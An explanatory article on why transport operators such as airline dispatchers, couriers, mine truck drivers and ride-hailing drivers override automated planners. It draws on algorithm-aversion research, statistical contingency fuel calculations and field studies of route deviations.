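# Why transport operators distrust automated planners, and whether explanation changes their minds

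## What is an automated transport planner, and what does it mean to trust one?

An automated planner is software that computes a route, schedule, diversion, fuel load or traffic decision for an operator. Operators are people who run or direct transport at work, such as flight dispatchers, air traffic controllers, rail signallers, pilots, ship's officers and delivery drivers. Airline flight-planning software works out a route, cruising altitudes and a fuel load, which a dispatcher checks before departure. On parts of the British railway, automatic route setting picks each train's path through the junctions while a signaller supervises. Routing software such as UPS's puts a van driver's stops in order, and weather-routing software proposes a course and speed for a ship's officers to follow or change.

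Some of these systems act unless the operator steps in, while others only make recommendations. An advisory is a single recommendation that the operator may accept, change or reject, and an override is a decision to change or reject it. Operators often override advisories, even when the plans save time, fuel or distance on average. A common view is that they do so because they do not understand how the software arrived at its plan, and that explaining it to them would help.

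### What a planner minimises

Most planners follow the same recipe. Their designers write down a cost, which is a formula that gives every possible plan a number, and a set of constraints that no plan may break. The software then searches the permitted plans for one with a low cost, if possible the lowest. For a flight, the cost might be:

cost = (fuel burned × price of fuel) + (flight time × cost per hour of flying)

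The constraints would cover closed airspace, the aircraft's performance and the legal minimum of reserve fuel.

"More efficient" means a lower score on that formula, usually averaged over many trips. Suppose a routing tool's route is five minutes faster than a driver's usual route on 80 mornings out of 100 and ten minutes slower on the other 20. The tool saves two minutes a day on average, so a manager comparing the totals would be right to prefer it. But a driver who could spot the 20 bad mornings in advance, and override the tool only on those days, would save an average of four minutes a day.

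The formula may also leave things out. A driver may know that a customer's gate stays locked until nine, or may care about finding a legal place to stop. If the formula and constraints don't include these things, the "optimal" route may not be the best one for the driver's actual job. So an override is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

### Trust is not the same as use

Trust is an operator's belief that the planner will serve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain. This definition comes from *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, though they call trust an attitude that rests on beliefs and feeds into intentions. More importantly, they separate trust from reliance, which is how far the operator's behaviour follows the planner's output. Acceptance is narrower than reliance and means taking a particular advisory as given or with small changes. Adoption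 is broader and means that an organisation's operators regularly use a planner in their daily work.

Operators' use of a planner does not always reflect their trust in it. A driver may think the software's route is poor but follow it because the employer disciplines anyone who leaves it. The company's records will then show every advisory accepted and the whole depot using the system, even though the driver does not trust it. Lee and See also mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

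Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer use from a trust questionnaire, or trust from a usage log.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the planner is good and low where it is poor, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See add that trust also varies in specificity. A dispatcher with highly specific trust might rely on the software's fuel figure but doubt its choice of diversion airport, or believe the software on a calm day but check it in a storm. A dispatcher with unspecific trust applies one opinion of the system to everything it does.

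Lee and See sort the grounds for an operator's trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. An operator might judge process partly by whether the planner tackles a problem as the operator would, a match that researchers call strategic conformance. Purpose is why someone built the system, and whether that reason fits the operator's goals. Trust that rests on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile.

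The scheme matters when trying to win operators over by explanation, because most explanations of a plan are about process. A driver who has watched the software send vans into the same traffic jam all week objects to its performance, while one who suspects that management bought it to get more stops out of each shift objects to its purpose. Explaining how the route was calculated probably wouldn't satisfy either of them.

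Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

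The word "disuse" suggests that the operator was wrong not to rely on the automation, but researchers sometimes use it before anyone has shown this. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, class rail signallers' interventions as disuse, though the signallers step in to keep delay down. Used this way, the word describes what the signallers did and leaves open whether the trains ran better as a result.

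### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people wrongly reject good software comes from forecasting, not transport. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. They chose whether to tie the bonus to a statistical model's predictions or to a person's, usually their own. The model forecast more accurately in every study. Before participants chose, the experimenters varied how much they saw of each forecaster's results.

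The largest of the studies, with 1,036 people recruited online, happened to use air travel. Participants predicted how each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, from facts such as its population rank and its count of major airports. The model missed by about 4.3 ranks on average and the participants by about 8.3. A later reanalysis of the raw data, *Reproducing the original findings*, gives the counts behind the result:

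| What participants had seen before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No results | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both sets of results | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's results made people less likely to bet on it, even though most of those who saw both sets of results (83% across the five studies) had just seen it perform better. In this study, seeing the model's results also lowered people's average confidence in it from 3.75 to 3.34 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues named the reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion", and attributed it partly to people forgiving human errors more readily than an algorithm's. They give the example of a commuter who shrugs off a bad guess about traffic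 but stops trusting the satnav after it makes the same mistake.

Seeing the model err made participants less likely to choose it, but more than four in ten still did. Of those who had seen nothing at all, 46% turned it down, so visible errors cannot fully explain the aversion, as the experimenters acknowledge. Participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, which may mean that aversion is stronger in people whose job the algorithm threatens to take over. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is across separate experiments.

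*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; published in a journal in 2018) was a follow-up that examined how to overcome the aversion. Participants predicted school pupils' percentile scores on a maths test and knew that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory study with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

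An online study with 816 people then tested tighter limits on adjustment. About 47% chose to use the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to ten, five or two percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68% respectively. People apparently wanted some control, but the amount mattered little to them. They also forecast more accurately when they could make adjustments, because more of them used the model.

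Adjusting the model's forecasts did not appear to improve accuracy. In a third study, people who chose to adjust within a limit of ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who used the model's forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who adjusted without any limit had an average error of 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts had one of 24.5. Participants chose their own method, so the comparison is rough. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test professional forecasters, and they warn that tight limits may not help when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks, as a driver at a locked gate usually does.

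There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to a control room or a cab. Balfe and colleagues point out that laboratory studies rely on novices who use a system only briefly and have artificial incentives, and that the studies usually offer a choice between turning automation on or off. Many operators can instead intervene for a moment and hand control back. Feedback also differs, because a forecaster eventually learns the right answer, whereas a driver who takes the software's route seldom finds out how long the other road would have taken.

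### What later work has confirmed and qualified

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) again found a benefit from control when they repeated the design in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The share of participants who chose the model rose from 51.1% to 73.9% when they could adjust its output by up to 50 bicycles.

The evidence for a general aversion to algorithms is weaker. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans where they thought it more capable and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual case (d = 0.27, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people favour AI. Route planning could fall into either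 group, because a manager may see a delivery round as a calculation while the driver sees 120 addresses that differ in ways the plan should account for.

A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covered consumers' responses to AI and found a smaller average aversion (d = −0.21). They consider this aversion strongly dependent on context and often an artefact of how researchers study it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when people evaluated human and algorithmic answers to economic questions.

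Research has not settled whether expertise makes aversion worse. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that earlier research found it stronger among experts in a field. Yet in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point rejected correct algorithmic advice at nearly the same rate as the general public, 44.4% compared with 45.1%. Cadets are still in training, so this result is limited evidence about dispatchers with 20 years of experience.

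Rejecting a better algorithm can also be rational. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) mathematically models a worker whose employer is trying to judge the worker's skill. Skilled workers have good reason to disagree with the algorithm more often than unskilled ones, so disagreement looks like skill. Workers therefore override the algorithm even when their own information is worse, and those who never override it may struggle to justify their jobs.

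### From explanation to use

The argument for explaining plans to operators is that explanation improves understanding, which raises trust, which in turn raises use. An explanation here is information that shows why the planner chose a particular plan. It may be contrastive, answering a question such as "why this route and not the motorway?" Transparency is a broader term for how much of the planner's inputs, reasoning and limits the operator can see.

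Each link in the chain can fail. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's prediction. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before any particular prediction, and may not have absorbed them, in which case the link that failed was understanding.

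Understanding can also lower trust. Dietvorst and colleagues raise the possibility that transparency puts people off by making it obvious that an algorithm will err. If a signaller learns that the software ignores a known bottleneck and trusts it less there, the explanation has both improved calibration and reduced acceptance.

Operators who trust a planner may still not use it, because they lack time or because overriding it protects their reputation. Use can also rise without any gain in understanding, as it did when forecasters were allowed to adjust a number by two percentiles. More use doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Over the 100 mornings in the earlier example, a driver who is persuaded by an explanation to follow the software every day saves two minutes on average, but gives up the chance to save four.

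## Why do flight dispatchers load more fuel than the computer recommends?

Fuel loading is a good place to study overrides because the software recommends a number of minutes of fuel and the airline records how many the dispatcher loaded. Dispatchers work on the ground, and about two hours before departure they choose a route and agree with the captain on how much fuel the flight will carry.

A US domestic flight carries several kinds of fuel. Mission fuel takes it to its destination. Reserve fuel would keep it in the air for another 45 minutes, and a flight should land without using it except in extraordinary circumstances. If the forecast at the destination is bad enough, federal rules also require fuel to reach an alternate airport. The flight-planning software calculates all of these amounts. Contingency fuel is extra fuel for storms, congestion and detours. The rules for domestic flights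 don't require any, so the amount depends on company policy and the dispatcher's judgement.

### How the software arrives at its number

Many airlines' software recommends an amount called statistical contingency fuel (SCF). Kang and Hansen (2017), in *Quantile Regression Based Estimation of Statistical Contingency Fuel*, describe the method at a large US airline. The software looks up the past year's flights between the same two airports in the same scheduled hour of departure. For each one it subtracts the planned mission fuel from the fuel the flight actually burned, and converts the difference into minutes of flying. A flight that burned eight minutes' more fuel than planned counts as +8, and one that burned five minutes' less counts as −5. The software then assumes that these differences follow a bell curve, and finds the value that 95% of flights should stay below:

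SCF95 = mean difference + 1.645 × standard deviation

A dispatcher who loads exactly SCF95 should expect one flight in 20 to use some of its reserve fuel. The software also shows SCF99, which uses 2.326 in place of 1.645 and should reduce this to one flight in 100.

### How much more dispatchers load

Kang and Hansen combined the airline's records from April 2012 to July 2013 with weather forecasts and traffic data, which gave them 335,394 flights with an SCF95 value. Contingency fuel varied widely among flights with the same SCF95, but it was systematically higher than the recommendation. They infer that dispatchers seldom trust the number, though the records show only low reliance on it, not the reason.

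Extra fuel makes an aircraft heavier, so it burns more. *Landing on empty* (Ryerson, Hansen, Hao and Seelhorst, 2015), an earlier study of the same airline, estimated that 1.04% of the fuel burned by an average flight goes on carrying additional contingency fuel. The same four researchers explain in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?* that they counted only contingency fuel above SCF99, a more cautious number than SCF95, plus fuel for alternate airports that the weather did not require. Three-quarters of flights carried at least 13 minutes more than SCF99, and the airline spent about $51.7 million a year carrying the excess.

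Kang and Hansen also cite a survey of 50 US pilots and dispatchers as finding that both groups always load more fuel than their airline suggests, but the survey did not compare what they loaded with any suggested value. The survey, reported in *Uncertainties that Flight Crews and Dispatchers Must Consider* (Trujillo, 1996), received replies from 18 pilots and nine dispatchers. The figure of 50 may come from the mailing list, which the return rates imply had just under 50 people on it. The pilots thought that dispatchers included enough fuel about two-thirds of the time, and they asked for more only about once in 79 flights.

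The direct evidence that dispatchers habitually load more fuel than the software recommends comes mostly from one airline, though it covers a very large number of flights. There is some indirect evidence from other airlines. Kang's doctoral dissertation, *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency* (2017), estimates that six large US airlines together spent $1.16 billion in 2012 carrying unused fuel beyond the reserve. That suggests generous loading across the industry, but it doesn't show how much fuel the software had recommended.

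### When the number deserves distrust

At that airline, the software pooled all flights on a route in a given hour regardless of aircraft type, even though its predictions of mission fuel were too high for some types and too low for others. On average, Airbus A319s burned 9.5 minutes' less fuel than planned, while the older MD88s burned 7.5 minutes' more.

Suppose a route has equal numbers of A319 and MD88 flights in the same hour. The pooled mean is −1.0 minutes. The pooled variance is the average of the two types' variances (84.7) plus the square of half the gap between their means (8.5² = 72.3), or 157. The standard deviation is its square root, about 12.5 minutes.

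| Flights | Mean difference (minutes) | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A319 | −9.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| MD88 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 22.2 |
| Equal mix of both | −1.0 | 12.5 | 19.6 |

The software would recommend 19.6 minutes for every flight. An A319 would carry almost 14 minutes more than it needs for 95% coverage. An MD88 would carry too little, so about 9% of MD88 flights would use some of their reserve, instead of the 5% implied by the label SCF95. This is only an illustration, since the averages come from the airline's whole network and few routes will have exactly this mix. But it shows how a dispatcher who has watched MD88s arrive with less fuel than planned could be right to distrust the recommendation for an MD88 without knowing any statistics.

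The recommendation also doesn't depend on the day's weather. Past storms are included in the average, so the number is the same whether the forecast is for clear skies or thunderstorms. Kang and Hansen estimate that a thunderstorm forecast at the destination raises the 95th percentile by 9.5 minutes, and a forecast of low cloud raises it by 5.3. The pilots and dispatchers in Trujillo's survey attributed 58% of the fuel used on unplanned events to weather. A dispatcher looking at the forecast therefore has important information that the software hasn't used, so adding fuel when bad weather is forecast is a sign of calibrated trust.

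Explanation seems unlikely to help here. SCF is a simple calculation that doesn't account for the aircraft type or today's forecast, and a dispatcher who learned this would have a reason to override it more often.

Still, the crudeness of the number can't fully explain why dispatchers add fuel. It is too high for some flights and too low for others, so a dispatcher who was only correcting its mistakes would go below it on many flights, such as an A319 in good weather. Kang and Hansen also calculated that if flights had carried exactly SCF95, about 3.0% would have used some of their reserve, fewer than the 5% that the method allows. The airline never recommended less than ten minutes, which probably accounts for some of the difference. By the method's own standard, then, the number was badly distributed among flights but not too low overall.

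### A better number, untested on dispatchers

Kang and Hansen's remedy is quantile regression. Ordinary regression predicts the average outcome for a flight with given characteristics, whereas quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile directly and doesn't need to assume a bell curve. For the 95th percentile, the computer looks for the prediction rule that gives the lowest total loss over past flights, where the loss for each flight is:

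- 0.95 × the minutes by which it burned more than predicted, or
- 0.05 × the minutes by which it burned less than predicted.

More generally, if *y* is the actual difference, *f* the prediction and *q* the percentile as a fraction, the loss is *q*(*y* − *f*) when *y* is above *f*, and (1 − *q*)(*f* − *y*) when it is below. At *q* = 0.95, predicting a minute too low adds 19 times as much loss as predicting a minute too high. Minimizing the loss raises the predictions until only about 5% of flights exceed them.

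The new method uses the aircraft type, distance, month, hour, airports, weather forecasts and how unpredictable the route was a year earlier. Kang and Hansen fitted three versions to 60% of the flights, tuned them on another 20% and tested them on the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than giving every flight the same number and 1 is perfect, the airline's SCF95 scored 0.07 and the best new version, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.24. It tended to recommend more fuel than SCF95 in bad weather and less in good weather.

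| Contingency fuel loaded | Flights using some reserve | Estimated saving over 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| What dispatchers actually loaded | 0.10% | – |
| New SCF95 | 1.41% | $24 million |
| New SCF95 plus 15 minutes | 0.11% | $8 million |

Saving the $24 million would mean 14 times as many flights landing after using some of their reserve. To get back to roughly the dispatchers' level of safety, Kang and Hansen had to add 15 minutes of fuel to every recommendation, which cut the saving by two-thirds, to $8 million. So most of the fuel that looks wasted in the first estimate was reducing risk, and the $8 million is a better measure of what more accurate numbers could achieve. A later journal version, *Quantile Regression–Based Estimation of Dynamic Statistical Contingency Fuel* (2021), puts the savings at $19 million to $65 million a year, with the lower figure applying at the current level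 of safety. Part of the increase may come from a higher fuel price, since Kang's dissertation gets the same $19 million using $3 a gallon, while the earlier paper used $2.

All these savings depend on dispatchers following the new numbers. Kang and Hansen assume they will, reasoning that a number is more believable if it rises in bad weather. Kang's dissertation also assumes "that dispatchers could be persuaded". Neither work reports a trial in which dispatchers received the improved recommendations, and no airline appears to have published one since. The assumption is plausible for dispatchers who object that the software ignores the weather, but much less so for those who simply want more than 95% protection.

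A more recent project adds explanations. Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations*, used data from a major European airline whose statistical model dates from 1986. That model is less crude than the American one because it already separates aircraft types and varies its coverage with the forecast and congestion. On 74,598 test flights from January to April 2025, quantile regression cut the fuel burned to carry excess contingency fuel by about 11% at a similar level of safety, a saving of about $162,000 over the four months. Lothaller and colleagues acknowledge that the old method already performs well. They see more immediate benefits in reducing pilots' need to add fuel of their own and in giving them clearer reasons for the recommended amount.

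They illustrate this with a chart for a single flight, which shows how each factor raises or lowers a base prediction of 5.6 minutes of contingency fuel. For example, forecast gusts add 1.4 minutes and the aircraft type subtracts 0.4. The final prediction is 8.3 minutes. They argue that such charts can build trust and reduce the extra fuel that crews add, but they didn't test them on pilots or dispatchers. A chart like this could reassure a dispatcher who suspects that the software hasn't accounted for the wind, but it wouldn't change who is responsible if the flight runs short of fuel.

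### Who answers for a short flight

US rules make the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and releasing a domestic flight. Loading too much fuel costs the airline a few more dollars, and probably nobody asks why. But if they load too little, the flight may have to divert or, at worst, declare an emergency, and both will have to explain their decision. This accountability gives operators a reason to override a recommendation even when they understand and believe it.

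A standard result from inventory theory shows how strong this reason can be. It is called the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Imagine adding fuel one minute at a time. Each extra minute is useful if the flight turns out to need it, and otherwise the flight has carried it for nothing. It makes sense to keep adding until the expected benefit of one more minute no longer exceeds its expected cost, which happens at this percentile of the possible outcomes:

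best quantile = cost of too little ÷ (cost of too little + cost of too much)

If each minute of missing fuel is 19 times as bad as each minute of extra fuel, the best quantile is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. If it is 99 times as bad, the best quantile is 99%. Anyone who recommends SCF95 is therefore implicitly assuming a ratio of 19 to 1.

In the dissertation, Kang calculates the ratio that would justify the fuel that 96 dispatchers loaded. The average was about 1,200 to 1, which implies a best quantile of 99.92%. In the earlier example of the A319 and MD88, even if the software treated the two aircraft separately and got both exactly right, a dispatcher with a ratio of 1,200 would override SCF95 on every flight. That dispatcher would want about 20 minutes of contingency fuel for the A319 and 36 for the MD88, roughly 14 minutes above the correct SCF95 in each case.

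The airline's own costs are lopsided too, so a ratio of 1,200 is less extreme than it sounds. The Kleinman Center article puts the direct cost of a diversion at about $25,000, and the fuel most aircraft burn to carry ten pounds for 2,000 miles at about one pound. Kang's figure for the average 45-minute reserve, 4,225 pounds, works out at about 94 pounds a minute. Carrying one extra minute of fuel for 2,000 miles therefore costs about $4 at $3 a gallon, so a diversion costs as much as carrying that minute on about 6,000 flights. The comparison is rough, since a flight that dips into its reserve doesn't necessarily divert, but it suggests that dispatchers are not being absurd.

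Dispatchers also handle enough flights that even a small risk comes up often. A setting of one flight in 20 may be a reasonable starting point for a statistician, but few dispatchers would want to defend it every day. Trujillo gives 35 flights a day as a typical workload for a dispatcher on overland routes. If 3.0% of them used some of their reserve, as they would with the airline's SCF95, a dispatcher would see about one such flight every working day. At the 0.10% that dispatchers actually achieved, it would be about one every 29 working days.

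Kang's ratio should be interpreted cautiously. It varied enormously, even between flights handled by the same dispatcher, and a few very high values pull up the average. The method also assumes that dispatchers know the true spread of fuel burn and weigh the costs rationally. A dispatcher who overestimates the danger, or who distrusts the planned mission fuel, will load more, and the calculation will treat this as placing a very high cost on running short. Loading records alone therefore can't show whether dispatchers add fuel because they distrust the planned figure or because they fear the consequences of running short.

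Kang also linked the ratios to a survey of the dispatchers' attitudes. Those who described themselves as attentive to detail tended to load less discretionary fuel. The survey measured attitudes to risk by asking about financial investments, and caution about these did not significantly predict how much fuel dispatchers loaded. This fits the idea that dispatchers' caution comes more from the job than from their temperament, though caution about investments may not be a good measure of caution about fuel.

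### Pressure to carry less

Airlines have sometimes set policies to reduce extra fuel. These policies penalize caution, but dispatchers still face unequal consequences for loading too much or too little. In 2008, when fuel prices reached a record, American Airlines pressed its dispatchers to load less extra fuel, and unions objected on safety grounds. Explaining the software's calculation more fully would not have settled that dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

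*Low-Cost Airline Pilots on Exercising Fuel-Loading Policies* (Dinler, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from interviews with seven pilots at three US low-cost airlines. One said captains at their airline could not add more than 300 pounds of fuel, about three minutes' worth at the burn rate in Kang's data, without consulting the dispatcher. Another recalled that when the policy was new, calling dispatchers to ask for fuel took time away from preparing the flight. Several felt that less spare fuel left them fewer options when something went wrong. One experienced pilot thought the company was working from "bad information and bad data" that looked good on paper but didn't match what happened on actual flights.

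Other pilots saw no safety problem, pointing out that the Federal Aviation Administration approves the airlines' manuals. One called the risk mainly a business one, because every flight still has its 45-minute reserve. Another pilot's dispatchers were happy to add fuel when given a reason. The pilots volunteered or were referred, so the interviews show what some pilots object to but not how common those objections are.

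The pilots also described flights that carried thousands of pounds of extra fuel, in one case 10,000 pounds from Atlanta to Chicago, because fuel was cheaper at the departure airport. This makes financial sense for airlines, but pilots may trust a fuel policy's purpose less if the company objects to the weight of fuel they want for safety and then loads far more to save money.

A flight-by-flight calculation can also miss the risk that one disruption will affect several aircraft at once. Dinler and colleagues cite investigations that raised this concern after a series of fuel-related emergencies at Ryanair, whose aircraft often operated with minimum fuel reserves. SCF treats each flight as a separate draw from past experience, but when a storm closes a busy airport, many flights need their contingency fuel on the same afternoon and must compete for the same alternate airports. A 5% chance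 of running short on each flight is then much more dangerous than if the shortfalls were independent.

Some safety researchers recommend more fuel than regulators require. Drees, Mueller and colleagues (2017), in *Risk analysis of the EASA minimum fuel requirements considering the ACARE-defined safety target*, examined Europe's minimum fuel rules against a target of less than one accident in ten million flights. They recommended raising the final reserve for jets from 30 minutes to 45, and planning to land with at least an hour's fuel. US domestic flights already carry a 45-minute reserve, but to meet the one-hour standard a dispatcher there would have to plan to land with another 15 minutes' fuel.

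## Why do drivers leave the routes an algorithm gives them?

Dispatchers who add fuel are thinking partly of what would happen to them if a flight ran short. Drivers who ignore a suggested route or waiting place usually risk much less, and their reasons are more varied. A driver may have information the planner lacks, rely on misleading personal experience, copy other drivers, or stand to lose money by complying. Explaining the plan might correct a mistaken belief, but it wouldn't give the planner the missing information or make up for lost earnings.

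### How far couriers stray from the fastest route

Drivers at a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States departed from the plan in three out of four deliveries, according to an MIT project by Li and Phillips cited in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* (Dieter, Caron and Schryen, 2023). The figure doesn't show whether the drivers' own order was slower or faster. Counts like this can also make a small change look large. For example, a driver who visits the last customer first and then follows the plan exactly reaches every customer in a different position from the planned one.

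In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) tried to measure how much time such choices add. They analysed 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops, driven over six months in Shanghai by couriers for Cainiao, a Chinese logistics company. For each completed delivery, they calculated the fastest route through the remaining addresses and checked whether the courier went next to the first address on that route.

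Couriers did so 47% of the time. With two parcels left, they matched the calculation in 65% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 14 or more left, they matched it less than 30% of the time, compared with 7% expected by chance for 14 addresses.

When couriers are free to choose, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's data show that they strongly prefer the nearest stop, even when going there makes the whole round longer. This is not direct evidence of distrust, because Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul worked out the fastest routes themselves and don't know what navigation tools the couriers had. The couriers may never have seen the routes they seemed to reject.

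The researchers put a number on this preference with a statistical model that gives each possible next stop a score. A stop gains 0.501 for being next on the fastest route, and it loses 1.265 and 0.318 respectively for each unit increase in the logarithms of its distance and travel time. If the stop on the fastest route is farther away than an alternative by a fraction Δ, in both distance and time, the two are equally attractive when:

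0.501 = (1.265 + 0.318) × ln(1 + Δ)

Once the better stop was more than 37% farther away (Δ = 0.37), couriers were more likely to choose the nearer one. They cared even more about distance when they had many parcels left, and during the evening rush hour.

The median route that couriers chose had a predicted time 54% longer than that of the fastest route, and only about 6% of routes were predicted to be as fast or faster. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no sign that the couriers were avoiding traffic jams missing from the model. If they had been, routes with slow predicted times should have turned out faster than predicted, but the data showed no such relationship. The researchers conclude that departing from the algorithm's routes hurt performance.

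They are probably right about the direction, but 54% is likely too high. Their calculation minimises only time and leaves out factors such as when an office opens or which parcel is at the front of the van. It also relies on predicted times for trips that nobody made. Suppose two routes would both take 60 minutes, but the model predicts 50 for one and 70 for the other. The calculation selects the 50-minute route, and a courier who drove the other appears to have wasted 20 minutes. With up to 19 stops, a vast number of routes are possible, so the one with the lowest predicted time will often be one whose time the model has underestimated.

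Experience made little difference to the median excess, which was 54% for couriers who had worked for more than 11 days and 55% for newer couriers. The mean excess differed more, at 83% and 125%, which suggests that a minority of very poor routes accounted for most of the newer couriers' disadvantage.

### What the driver can see

Open-pit gold mines use automated planners to send haul trucks to the shovels that load them and the sites where they dump. *Analysis of the Interaction between Human Operator and Automated Dispatch* covers four weeks at a Nevada mine in 2011, where Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson held focus groups with 20 drivers and collected 86 questionnaires. In an earlier study of two mines, they had found that drivers considered the dispatch system inflexible and hard to operate.

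The Nevada drivers generally trusted their system, giving it an average trust rating of 5.05 on a seven-point scale, and they mostly agreed with the assignments it gave them (5.27). But they gave their lowest rating, 3.86, to the statement that it reacted well to sudden changes. For example, a shovel must often move as it digs into the bank, and the move can take several minutes. The software didn't allow for this and kept sending trucks, which queued with their engines idling. Drivers could see the problem and ask for another assignment, and the option to reassign themselves was the feature they liked most (6.31).

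These drivers seem to have had fairly well-calibrated trust: they followed the system on ordinary trips and overrode it when they could see that it was out of date. Explaining the algorithm to them would not have moved the trucks out of the queue, because the planner lacked information that the drivers had. Of the 86 drivers, 68 wanted to report a shovel's status and 66 wanted to report blocked roads. Stahl and colleagues recommended that the dispatch system use drivers as sensors.

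It is less clear whether the overrides helped the mine as a whole. The evidence is mainly drivers' opinions and the researchers' observations, with no comparison of how much material the trucks moved with and without manual reassignments. A driver at the back of a queue knows that the shovel ahead has stopped, but not whether other trucks are already heading to the next one.

Delivery drivers have local knowledge too. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul mention couriers who avoid streets near schools in the morning or visit offices when somebody will be there to accept a parcel. They also cite Mao and colleagues (2019), who found that drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster. That is a reason to ask drivers why they left the plan before trying to stop them, though it doesn't prove that an experienced driver's changes always improve the route.

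### When experience misleads

Personal experience can also be a poor guide. In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used detailed work records and surveys to study drivers on a large ride-hailing platform in Asia as it introduced recommendations about where to find passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time.

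A driver's experience of one street corner on Friday evenings may be more relevant than a city-wide forecast, but it is usually a small sample. A mistaken impression can also last, because drivers who avoid a place learn nothing more about it. Suppose drivers who go to a particular district find a passenger quickly on 70% of evenings. The chance that a driver's first two visits both go badly is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If drivers give up when this happens, about 90 of every 1,000 who try the district will avoid it from then on because they were unlucky.

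These drivers doubt how well the planner performs rather than how it works, so an explanation could help if it showed how long others had waited at the same place. Even then, a driver might reasonably wonder whether last month's average wait applies tonight.

Liu and colleagues treat the drivers' reluctance as algorithm aversion because the platform designed the advice to help drivers choose better locations. But they note that algorithms with system-wide objectives can create misaligned incentives. If following some of the advice would have cost a driver money, rejecting that advice was not aversion to a superior algorithm. It is therefore better established that drivers tend to follow personal experience than that they were wrong to do so.

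Experience may also make advice less necessary. *Learning on the Go* (Jiang and Sinchaisri, 2025) analysed 1.2 million orders completed by 5,292 gig workers for a retail delivery platform in New York City. The workers chose which orders to shop for and deliver, and the platform marked some as recommended, so the advice was about which jobs to take rather than which roads to use.

Jiang and Sinchaisri compared each order a worker accepted with the others available in the preceding hour. During their first 53 orders, newcomers who went on to complete at least 129 in the year were considerably more likely to choose an order if it was recommended. After that, recommendations had no detectable effect on their choices. In their first dozen orders, these workers followed recommendations more than workers who left the platform sooner, so they hadn't been sceptical from the start.

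New workers became more punctual over roughly their first 350 orders, but the study doesn't establish whether ignoring the recommendations helped or hurt. The workers were also learning the layout of shops and how to manage several orders at once, and some of the less punctual ones may have quit. Workers may have ignored the recommendations because the app also displayed each order's estimated pay, locations and delivery window, and those who had learned to judge these details may have had little use for a "recommended" label.

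Experience appears to have the opposite effect among ride-hailing drivers. Liu and colleagues report that more experienced drivers, and those for whom the algorithm had worked well, were less inclined to copy their peers and more likely to adopt its advice. This could be partly because these drivers can't inspect their next fare in the same way before moving to another district, so advice may stay useful to them for longer.

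### Following other drivers

Liu and colleagues identified drivers' tendency to copy their peers as the other main reason they ignored the platform's recommendations. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when other drivers' actions contradicted it, and they copied one another's choice of location especially when they were uncertain.

Drivers sometimes have good reason to copy each other. If several taxis are waiting outside a theatre, their drivers may know that a show is about to finish. But a crowd can be much weaker evidence than its size suggests. Suppose two drivers choose a spot for good reasons, and six more join because they see others there. A ninth driver sees eight people who seem to agree, although only two judged the spot independently. Each new arrival also makes the spot worse for the others, because they all compete for the same passengers.

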